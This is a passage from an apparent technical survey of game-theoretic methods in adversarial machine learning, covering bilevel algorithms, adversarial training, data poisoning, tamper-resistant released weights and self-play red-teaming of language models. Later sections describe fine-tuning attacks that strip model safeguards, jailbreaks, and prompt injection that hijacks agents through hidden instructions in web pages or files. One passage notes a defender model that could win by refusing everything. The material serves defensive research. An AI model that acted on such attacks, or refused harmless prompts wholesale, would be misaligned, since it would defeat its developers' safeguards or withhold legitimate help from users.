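Newer algorithms use more curvature information to reach a local equilibrium in fewer steps. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm …* (Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi, 2026) uses an idea from control engineering. Its algorithm tracks the follower's gradient and the leader's total gradient, which must both be zero at the equilibrium. Each step pushes both towards zero and adds a correction that cancels the effect of one on the other. If the curvature conditions hold along the way, both gradients come close to zero within a finite number of steps.

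They tested it on a single game with one variable per player. Both players minimise costs:

leader: (α − 1)² + 0.6αβ + 0.15β²,

follower: (β − 0.8α + 0.2α³)² + 0.1β⁴.

The method reached the required accuracy from all 500 random starts, in a median of 26 iterations. Two existing methods that use the follower's curvature also succeeded every time but took 456 iterations. Three methods based on plain gradients never succeeded, and all ended with an error of 0.213.

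Both players' own slopes are zero at α ≈ 0.84 and β ≈ 0.53, where the leader's total gradient is 0.213. The plain methods had evidently converged to this point, where the leader ignores the follower's response. Her cost there is about 0.332, compared with 0.320 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, α ≈ 0.73 and β ≈ 0.48.

The speed comparison is less informative. All methods used gains of 0.0135. If this factor also scales the steps of the Newton-type competitors, each iteration removes only 1.35% of their remaining error, which would explain why they took about 950 iterations. With full steps, Newton's method often needs only a few iterations. The new method must also invert a matrix with one row for every variable of both players, which comes to 35,904 rows for the wine game. Some entries require third derivatives of the attacker's utility. Zenati and colleagues report no test of that size.

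### Who leads when both sides learn

So far the leader and follower have had fixed roles, and the learning rates have only determined whether an algorithm finds the right equilibrium. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a contest between real organisations, relative speed can also determine which player leads. The paper studies a company that classifies people or messages and a population that adapts to the classifier.

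Spam filtering is their running example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to study it and write emails that get past it, so the company is the leader. But if the company retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, today's filter will be replaced before the new emails have had much effect. Spammers then have to choose emails that will cause the filter to change in their favour, which makes them the leaders and the company the follower.

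Zrnic and colleagues prove this for a model in which both sides learn from experience, with the slower side updating once per round and the faster side many times. As the number of fast updates per round grows, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. When the company leads, the main theorem also requires the company's value function, stated as a loss, to be convex.

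A player in a zero-sum game is never worse off following than leading if neither side randomises. In the first example, suppose both choices are limited to between −1 and 1. As the leader, the defender commits to α = 0 and her loss is 0. If the attacker commits first, he chooses β = 0, since any other β would help her. She then moves to 1 or −1, and her loss is −0.5.

Outside zero-sum games, both sides can prefer the attacker to lead. In a regression model from Zrnic and colleagues, people can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted scores. The results below are for a single feature with true weight 1 and B = 2, and they leave out the noise in the data.

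| | Company leads | Population leads |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the company uses | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Company's loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in predicted score | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When the company leads, people shift as far as they can because the weight is already fixed. The company expects this, so it gives the feature little weight. When the population leads, a larger shift would make the company trust the feature less, so people hold back. The company can then use a more informative weight, and both sides gain. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

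This example depends on the regression having no intercept. With one, the company could subtract the common shift and lose nothing. But Zrnic and colleagues prove that the finding also holds for a logistic classifier in which only people with a negative label can shift their features. Neither side is ever worse off when the population leads, whatever the original data. Simulations with 100 data points were consistent with this, and the two orders gave the same result when manipulation was tightly limited.

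The model treats the whole population of attackers as one player. A single spammer among thousands barely affects how a filter is retrained, so he has little reason to hold back. The gains from letting attackers lead are therefore most plausible when attackers are few or coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-share drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares.

### A defender who retrains rarely

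A defender who updates her model twice a year acts as the leader even if she doesn't intend to. Retraining each time on the latest attacks is then a poor strategy, because it treats the attacker's last move as fixed. In the bounded example, suppose she starts at α = 1 and the attacker responds with β = 1. At the next update she switches to α = −1, and her loss drops to −3. Once the attacker moves to β = −1, her loss rises to 1 and stays there until she switches back.

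If he needs a share s of each period to adapt, her average loss is 1 − 4s. Committing to α = 0 gives her a loss of 0, so chasing the latest attack is better only if she retrains often enough that he needs more than a quarter of each period to adapt.

A slow defender could look for the best commitment by trial and error. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a method in which the defender releases slightly altered models and observes her losses, without knowing what the attackers want. After T releases of a model with d parameters, the guaranteed bound on her average excess loss is proportional to √d/T^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many releases. The paper's simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, which would take more than 4,000 years for a company that retrains monthly. A slow defender therefore has to work out the attackers' response before each release, by simulating them and using the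 total gradient.

Developers who publish a model's weights are at the far end of this scale. They cannot update a copy that someone else holds, so an attacker who fine-tunes that copy is the faster player, however slowly he works.

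## What goes wrong when the attacker is solved only approximately

A defender who stops solving the attacker's optimisation problem early prepares for a weaker attacker than the one she will face. Her own optimisation then makes the error worse, because it selects commitments that do well against the weaker attacker, and these are often the ones where her model of him is most wrong.

The one-coordinate game of Naveiro and Ríos Insua shows how large the damage can be. Its utilities are:

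u_A = −3(β − α)² and u_D = −7α − β².

An attacker who responds fully sets β = α, so the defender's actual payoff is −7α − α², which is at most 12.25. Suppose she instead models an attacker who starts at β = 0 and takes a few gradient steps of size 0.1, each covering 60% of the remaining distance to α. If the steps together cover a share r of the initial distance, she expects a payoff of −7α − r²α² and chooses α = −3.5/r².

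| Steps in her model | Share r | Her choice of α | She expects | She gets against a full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −9.72 | 34.0 | −26.5 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −4.96 | 17.4 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −3.57 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| exact response | 1 | −3.5 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

Optimising against the one-step model leaves the defender worse off than simply choosing α = 0, which gives her 0. She thinks a very low α is safe because she expects the attacker to follow only 60% of the way. The model therefore overstates her utility by 0.64α², which is 7.8 at the true optimum and 60.5 at the point she chooses. More accurate differentiation doesn't help, because unrolling already gives the exact gradient of the truncated game.

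A common shortcut is to keep the attacker's last response and improve it by one step after each change in α, instead of restarting him at zero. In this game his response then catches up with the defender's changes, so she no longer misjudges his final response. But if she differentiates through only the latest step, she gets dβ/dα = 0.6 instead of 1. Her estimated gradient, −7 − 1.2α, is zero at α ≈ −5.83. She correctly expects a utility of 6.8 there, but a different α would give her more.

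### Adversarial training

An error in dβ/dα does no harm in a zero-sum game if the attacker's response is exact, and *adversarial training* relies on this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. The defender chooses the weights α of an image classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation β to each image and may change each pixel value by at most ε. She solves:

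minimise V(α) over α, where V(α) is the average over images of the highest loss L(α, β) that an allowed β can cause.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of images and start each perturbation at a random allowed point.
2. Seven times, move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change larger than 8.
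3. Update the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the altered images.

The second step is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), run to increase the loss. Each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Mądry and colleagues used 40 inner steps for handwritten digits.

The weight update ignores how the perturbation β would change with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the second step finds an exact and unique maximum. The ignored term is then zero because, as in any zero-sum game, the slope of the loss in β is zero at that maximum, except for pixels held firmly at a limit, and those don't move when the weights change slightly.

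Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions. Mądry and colleagues point out that their networks have kinks and that seven steps find only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the maximum is only approximate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the defender's gradient can be misleading if the inner solution is far from the best.

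Even when the attacker's problem is solved exactly, the defender can step in the wrong direction if the solution is not unique. Suppose the defender chooses α₁ and α₂ to minimize the loss α₁ + 2α₂β, and the attacker chooses β between −1 and 1 to maximize it. At α₁ = α₂ = 0, every β is a best response. If the defender's software returns β = 1, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size 0.1 takes her to (−0.1, −0.2). The attacker then switches to β = −1, and her loss rises from 0 to 0.3. Averaging the gradients for β = 1 and β = −1 gives (1, 0), and a step of the same size along that average lowers the loss to −0.1 for every β. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a similar method, proposed by Latorre and colleagues in 2023, that looks for the best weighted combination of gradients from several worst-case examples.

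Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the approximation was good enough. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each image they tested. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against a seven-step attack, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 50.0% under that attack. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%.

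### Networks that beat only their training attack

The attacker that needs the least computation uses the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), a single step that moves every pixel to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. Training against it can fail the same way as the one-step model in the opening game.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and BETA is the attack introduced in the paper.

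| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 10-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (FGSM) | 75.4 | 94.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 10-step PGD | 83.2 | 47.4 | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| 10-step BETA | 85.3 | 51.1 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

The network trained on one-step attacks is more accurate on images altered by that attack than on unaltered ones. This should alert the defender, because the attacker can leave an image alone, so a true best response can never raise her accuracy. Mądry and colleagues saw similar behaviour and explain that the network overfits to the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces. One step finds a good attack when the loss is close to linear over the allowed range, so the defender can lower her training loss by choosing weights that make the loss far from linear there.

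Stopping earlier would have avoided the collapse. Robey and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out data, and for one-step training that checkpoint still had 41.6% accuracy under APGD.

One-step methods are fast, so researchers have tried to repair them, but the repairs don't always carry over to new data. *SORA* (2026) reports that a tissue-image classifier trained with N-FGSM, a one-step method, had 74.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 1.9% under strong attack. The fast method that the paper proposes, also called SORA, reached about 35.5% under the same attack.

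That attack was AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods and has become standard. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three tasks, with accuracies in percent.

| Task and limit per pixel | Under AutoAttack | Unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
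|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may be possible today. Part of the gap on unaltered images comes from the choice of network. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the task.

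A perfect score on CIFAR-10 is probably impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates a ceiling near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original class, even to people. With 2024 methods, reaching that ceiling would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips.

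### When the attacker maximises the wrong quantity

More steps don't help if the attacker's objective is wrong. A real attacker wants the classifier to make a mistake, but the error on a single image is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Adversarial training therefore replaces it with a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

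With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the network makes a mistake, so it is an upper bound on the error. The defender can therefore make mistakes rare by making the cross-entropy small. Robey and colleagues point out that an attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy instead of the error is not guaranteed to cause more mistakes, since he can raise an upper bound without raising the error.

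A version of their example has ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one wrong class with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The network still picks the correct class, although the cross-entropy is 3.2 bits. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the network misclassifies the input, with a cross-entropy of only about 1.03 bits. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and fails to cause an error.

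Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the *negative margin*:

M_j = (score of class j) − (score of the correct class).

The attacker solves one margin-maximisation problem for each wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the true maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it fools the network; otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images, while the attacker maximises the margin, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

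The proposed attack, BETA, runs ordinary gradient steps on all nine problems. Against nine leading defences, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, which ran for 100 steps with five restarts. This supports the argument about the objective, but an existing targeted version of APGD, also run for 30 steps, did as well as BETA or very slightly better against all nine defences.

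Training with BETA mainly prevents *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. Under a 40-step attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at the end of training, while the BETA-trained network's fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so a developer who already stops training early gains little robustness from the extra computation BETA uses to attack every wrong class.

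Because the players in the new game have different objectives, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies ignoring how the perturbation changes with the weights. The published algorithm still appears to ignore this, updating the weights with the perturbation held fixed, as in ordinary adversarial training. The neglected term need not be zero. It may be small in practice, since pixels held at their limits contribute nothing to it, but Robey and colleagues' guarantee applies to the formulation and not to this shortcut.

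### Poisoning a model that will retrain

When the follower trains a whole model, the leader can't compute the follower's exact response and has to decide how much of the training to simulate. In the poisoning game of Lu and colleagues, the attacker leads and the developer follows. The attacker may add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. He trains a network that turns clean images into poisoned ones instead of optimising each example separately, so a larger share of poison doesn't take longer to compute.

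In each round, the attacker takes one step along his total gradient and the simulated developer takes 20 gradient steps on the mixed data. After 200 passes through the data, Lu and colleagues discard the simulated developer and train a new model from scratch on the poisoned set. They measure the damage on this new model, so the result excludes damage that occurs only because the simulated developer was not fully trained.

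The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the new model lost on handwritten digits for different numbers of steps per round.

| Attacker steps | Developer steps | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

If the simulated developer never retrains, the attack has almost no effect, but adding more developer steps does not always make the attack stronger. Twenty attacker steps with one developer step did the most damage but took about ten times as much computation as the default setting. The simulated developer keeps her weights from one round to the next, so even one step at a time lets her follow the attacker. When Lu and colleagues reset those weights every round, the small network lost 1.27 points instead of 1.50.

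The attacker's objective mattered more than the number of steps. In a zero-sum version, where the attacker maximises the developer's training loss, the poison lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and raised a convolutional network's by 0.42 points. Reversing the order of play so that the developer led also weakened the attack, reducing the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.47 points instead of 1.11.

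On CIFAR-10, the default attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network, by 5.54 points and took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. A developer might tolerate such losses, but a better algorithm might find an attack that does more damage.

### Weights that resist tampering

When a developer releases a language model's weights, the follower attacks by training the model further. TAR ("tampering attack resistance"), a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, trains the model against simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps. They start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each of 750 outer steps, TAR samples attacks, runs them, and changes the pre-attack weights so that the attacked model does worse on dangerous subjects. A second term in the loss preserves the model's general abilities.

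Differentiating through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attacker's change to the weights as a constant. If the defender moves a weight by 0.01 before the attack, the method assumes that the attacked weight also moves by 0.01. But suppose each step of fine-tuning covers 10% of the remaining distance to the attacker's preferred weight. After 64 steps, only 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, of the defender's original change remains, whereas TAR assumes that all of it does. Real training losses have many good solutions, so the defender's influence may not fade this fast, but the approximation can't be used to detect when it does.

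The choice of the defender's loss also mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximising the attacker's training loss, as earlier work had done. The attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps but soon fell again, so the model had learned to disrupt only the start of the attack. They got better results by maximising the entropy of the model's predictions, which pushes the attacked model towards guessing. After enough training, this objective hindered the simulated attacker throughout all 64 steps.

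They then tested the models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Best other safeguard after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
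| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

TAR is a large improvement on the earlier safeguards, and it held against attacks nearly eight times as long as those in training. But it lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, and it did much less to protect the model's refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts still worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

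The averages overstate how well the defence works, because a real attacker would use whichever of the 26 attacks worked best, and some did succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues report uneven protection against attacks that train only a small number of parameters and against some unfamiliar learning rates. They show that a developer can patch such a weakness once she knows about it, but she cannot patch weights that others have already downloaded. Other researchers have since questioned how durable such safeguards are.

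### Training attackers and defenders together

A developer can train a second language model to find attacks instead of simulating a fixed attack procedure, so that the attacker improves along with the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates between the two models, training one for a set number of steps while the other stays frozen. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's. Before the alternation begins, the attacker trains alone against a fixed defender.

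In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a given prompt, and as defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. Some of the original prompts are harmless, and the attacker also scores if the defender refuses one of those. Without this rule, the defender could win by refusing everything.

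In a simplified zero-sum version of the game, the defender is provably safe at any Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that a refusal earns the defender zero reward and an unsafe answer earns a negative one. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would use that prompt or a worse one, and the defender's average reward would be negative. The defender could then do better by always refusing, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

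If each player is within δ of a best response, the argument still holds and guarantees a reward of at least −2δ on every prompt. But the developer has to know δ. An attacker who has stopped improving may not have found the prompt that works, and the developer could not tell this from the training run.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On models that had already received safety training, it reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender settled into a few repetitive themes, while those trained against a changing one produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning.

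OpenAI has used the idea at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in *prompt injection*, which hijacks an AI agent through instructions hidden in a web page or file. The attacker may alter one tool response or a small set of files, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting its attack. A separate check withholds the reward for any attack that a real adversary could not carry out.

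This game is not zero-sum, because the defender also has to finish its original task. GPT-Red trains against many different defenders at once, so it can't rely on any single defender's quirks. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model, and OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also succeeded more often than the human participants did in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming challenge, which differed from its training scenarios. Using a separate attacker model, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack in response to the defender's answers worked better than making independent attempts with the same number of queries. A test that only repeats independent attempts will therefore underestimate an attacker that adapts.

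### Testing a solution

The most direct test is to fix the defender's choice and give a new attacker a larger budget than the one she trained against. In the opening game, she used the one-step model, chose α = −9.72 and predicted a utility of 34.0. The same choice gives her only 1.4 against a two-step attacker and −24.5 against a five-step attacker, so testing with a single extra step would have exposed the problem. She should keep raising the attacker's budget until her utility stops falling.

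Restarts are worth trying as well. Against Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which had trained on 40-step attacks, longer attacks and more restarts each found additional errors:

| Attack steps | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The tests should also include different kinds of attack, because no single method is reliably the strongest. In Robey and colleagues' results for the PGD-trained network, the more sophisticated APGD lowered accuracy less than plain 10-step PGD did. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) runs PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five restarts, and adds attacks computed on a different network. Its own model starts from a random internal state, so the main attack averages over many random draws. Attacks computed on a different network should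 normally be weaker than those computed on the tested model itself. If they are stronger, the tested model's gradients are probably a poor guide for finding attacks.

A defender should test her design against attackers she has not already used to improve it. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after these had broken earlier versions of TAR. That was sensible engineering, but it makes the final model's success against those attacks weaker evidence of how it would fare against a new one.

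The gap between the utility the defender assumed and the utility she achieves is a useful summary of these problems, and it was 60.5 for the one-step model. But a small gap does not prove that she chose well, since the shortcut that stopped at α = −5.83 had no gap. She can detect a poor choice by changing α slightly, recomputing the attacker's full response and checking whether her utility rises. Moving α from −5.83 to −5.73 raises it from 6.8 to 7.3.

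### Upper bounds on the attacker

The payoff of each attack the defender tries is a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve. Even if a thousand attacks fail, the attacker may still have a better one.

Random restarts don't close this gap in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose gradient steps find a damaging attack only if they start inside a region containing it that spans 90% of each value's allowed range. That region fills only 0.9^3072 of the allowed set, or about 10^−141, so a hundred thousand random starts would almost certainly miss it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their restarts cannot rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

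A *certified bound* is a provable upper limit on what the attacker can achieve, which the defender computes from the structure of the game instead of by searching for attacks. This is easy when the attacker's utility is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. His best response then lies no further from his current choice than the length of his gradient there divided by μ.

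In the opening game, μ is 6. After one step against α = −9.72, the attacker is at β = −5.83 and his gradient is −23.3, so his best response is within 3.89 of that point. It could be as low as −9.72, which would give the defender −26.5. She could have computed this bound without running the attacker any further, and she would have known that her forecast of 34.0 was not safe. The same check works in the wine game, where the attacker's cost is strongly convex.

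Neural networks generally have no such curvature, so the defender has to bound their outputs in another way. One method computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take as the input varies. These bounds are valid but can be very loose. Suppose β lies between −1 and 1, two units both compute β, and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but because the method uses only the range of each unit, it gives bounds of −2 and 2.

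Together, an attack and a certificate bound a classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack. If the strongest known attack leaves the classifier with 75% accuracy and a certificate guarantees 60%, that accuracy is between 60% and 75%. Stronger attacks or better certificates can narrow the range.

A certificate covers only the attacks in the set it assumes, so a bound for pixel changes of up to 8 does not cover a rotated image. For prompts, even specifying that set is difficult. For released weights, the bound would have to hold through hundreds of updates to billions of parameters, and a little looseness in the bound at each update could add up until the certificate ruled out almost nothing.

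## Randomised defences over continuous choices

Suppose both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the utilities are:

u_D = (α − β)² = −u_A.

The defender wants to be far from the attacker, and he wants to match her. If she commits to any single α, he copies it and she gets 0. If she instead tosses a coin between −1 and 1, and he knows the odds but not the result, her expected utility is:

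½(1 + β)² + ½(1 − β)² = 1 + β².

The attacker's best response is β = 0, which gives the defender a payoff of 1. No other mix gives her more, because the attacker can always choose β = 0, and her payoff is then α², which is at most 1.

### When mixing helps

Mixing helps here because the defender's utility is convex in α. In a zero-sum game where her utility is concave in α for every β, the defender can replace any mixed strategy with its average and do at least as well against every attack. For example, if she wanted to be close to the attacker and he wanted to be far from her, she would choose α = 0 and get −1, and every mix would give her less.

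Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if the utilities are continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. If the game is also zero-sum, the defender's strategy in this equilibrium is her best commitment, as in finite games, so most of the methods below look for a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

The theorem gives no way to compute the equilibrium and does not limit how many choices the players have to mix. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) write in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that some continuous games have only equilibria that mix uncountably many choices. They also prove that a finite mix can get arbitrarily close to equilibrium, although it may need many choices.

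### Growing a finite list

Adam and colleagues extended the double oracle method from finite games to continuous ones. Each player starts with a short list of choices, and each round has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game with a linear program.
2. Over the whole continuous space, find each player's best response to the other's current mix.
3. Add these two responses to the lists.

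The second step also gives lower and upper bounds on the value of the full game. The lower bound is what the defender's current mix earns against the attacker's best response, and the upper bound is what her best response earns against his current mix. The method stops when the bounds are close enough. The table shows a run on the opening example in which both players start with only the number 1.

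| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Value of small game | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the linear program returns equal probabilities for 1 and −1. A mix of 3/4 and 1/4 also solves the small game in round 4, but the attacker could then limit the defender's expected payoff to 0.75 by choosing β = 0.5. The method would add 0.5 to the attacker's list and continue.

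Adam and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ε above zero, the method reaches an ε-equilibrium after finitely many rounds, but they leave open how many. In their experiments it converged faster than *fictitious play*, an older method in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. The starting lists mattered a great deal in one game, where two armies divide their forces among battlefields.

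The linear program is quick to solve while the lists are short. Most of the computation goes into finding the two best responses, which have to be global optima for the proof to hold. Adam and colleagues used grid search in one dimension and mixed-integer programming in the battlefield game. If the defender's choice were a neural network, finding its best response would mean training a new network to a global optimum in every round.

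*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the method beyond two-player zero-sum games.

### Moving particles

Instead of adding new choices, a player can keep a fixed number of them and move them around. Suppose the defender mixes n points α_i with probabilities a_i, and the attacker mixes m points β_j with probabilities b_j. These weighted points are called *particles*. At each step, the defender updates:

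α_i ← α_i + σ Σ_j b_j ∂_α u_D(α_i, β_j),

a_i ← a_i exp(η Σ_j b_j u_D(α_i, β_j)),

and then rescales the a_i so that they add up to 1. Each point moves in the direction that raises her utility, and probability shifts towards the points that earn more. The attacker does the same with his own utility. A step needs the utility and its gradients for all nm pairs of points, so 100 particles per player require 10,000 pairs.

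In the opening example, suppose the defender starts with two equally weighted points at 0.2 and 0.3, the attacker starts with one point at 0.1, the weights stay fixed and the steps are small. Both her points first move right, away from him. He follows their average and overtakes the nearer one, which then moves left. Her points end at −1 and 1 and his ends at 0, which is the equilibrium. If both her points had started at 0.2, they would have had the same gradient and never separated, and he would have caught them at 1.

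Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, show that equally weighted particles can also collapse to a stationary point that is not an equilibrium. One remedy is to add random noise to every move. They prove that if the noisy process converges in the limit of many particles, it converges to an approximate equilibrium, and less noise gives a better approximation. They do not prove that it converges, and with little noise it may do so very slowly or not at all. They also give a convergence result for particles whose weights change as they move, but *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropic mean-field min-max games* (2024) notes that this result gives no explicit rate and applies when the weight changes dominate the movement.

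In *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium of Continuous Games*, Wang and Chizat (2022) obtain a convergence rate by changing the update. In the practical version, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the point they reach, and use those gradients to take the real step from their starting point. This update converged in experiments, while the plain one sometimes did not.

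The main theorem covers an idealised version of the method that solves a small min-max problem exactly at each step. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step if the game has a unique equilibrium with finitely many points, the utility curves properly at those points, and the players start close enough to the equilibrium. For the practical version, the proof covers only the case where each player has exactly as many particles as the equilibrium needs.

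Finding a close starting point takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The players can find one by covering the space with particles and adjusting only the weights, but reaching an error of ε this way takes on the order of (1/ε)^d particles in d dimensions, the same growth rate as for a grid.

If the players choose networks, every particle is a whole network. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained mixtures of GANs with weighted particles, but *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games* (2022) lists the amount of computation such training needs as an unsolved problem.

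### Learning to patrol a forest

A defender can also train a neural network to produce the distribution. *Policy Learning for Continuous Space Security Games Using Neural Networks* (Kamra, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tries this on a game about illegal logging.

The forest is a disc of radius 1. Lumberjacks walk from the edge straight towards the centre, stop somewhere, cut all trees within 0.04 and walk back the way they came. Guards hide in the forest and catch any lumberjack whose path passes within 0.1 of them. A caught lumberjack loses his trees and pays a penalty. Each guard's position and each lumberjack's stopping point is given by two numbers, a distance from the centre and an angle. With eight guards and eight lumberjacks, the defender and the attacker each choose 16 numbers. Even a coarse grid of 360 cells would give the defender about 2.8 × 10^20 possible placements.

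Their algorithm, OptGradFP, draws each coordinate from a bell-shaped distribution squeezed into the allowed range, with its own centre and spread. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw placements for both players from their current distributions and store them in a memory.
2. Pick old rounds from the memory and replay them, keeping the opponent's stored placement but drawing a new one for the player who is learning.
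3. Change that player's distribution so that the placements that earned more become more likely.

The memory makes each player respond to the opponent's whole history, as in fictitious play. The third step uses a *policy gradient*, which needs the probability of each placement but not the slope of the utility.

The table compares five methods on one forest. The score estimates the attacker's best payoff against the final patrol, so lower is better for the defender.

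| Method | How it learns | Attacker's payoff | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot adjustment | both players best respond to the latest strategy | 661 | 2.3 |
| StackGrad | attacker best responds, defender takes gradient steps | 596 | 1.5 |
| OptGrad | both take gradient steps, no long memory | 481 | 1.0 |
| StackGradFP | StackGrad with a long memory | 399 | 5.1 |
| OptGradFP | both take gradient steps, long memory | 398 | 3.4 |

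The memory accounted for most of the difference. The methods without it kept oscillating and left large parts of the forest open. But the scores probably understate what an attacker could take, because Kamra and colleagues estimated the attacker's best response by drawing 25 random attacks and keeping the best one, which covers very little of a 16-dimensional space.

They also trained a network that takes a forest map and outputs a distribution over patrols. Training on 1,000 forests took about seven days, after which the network needed 90 milliseconds for each new forest. On ten new forests, the attacker's estimated payoff averaged 332 against the network's patrols and 280 against patrols computed separately for each forest.

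### Turning noise into actions

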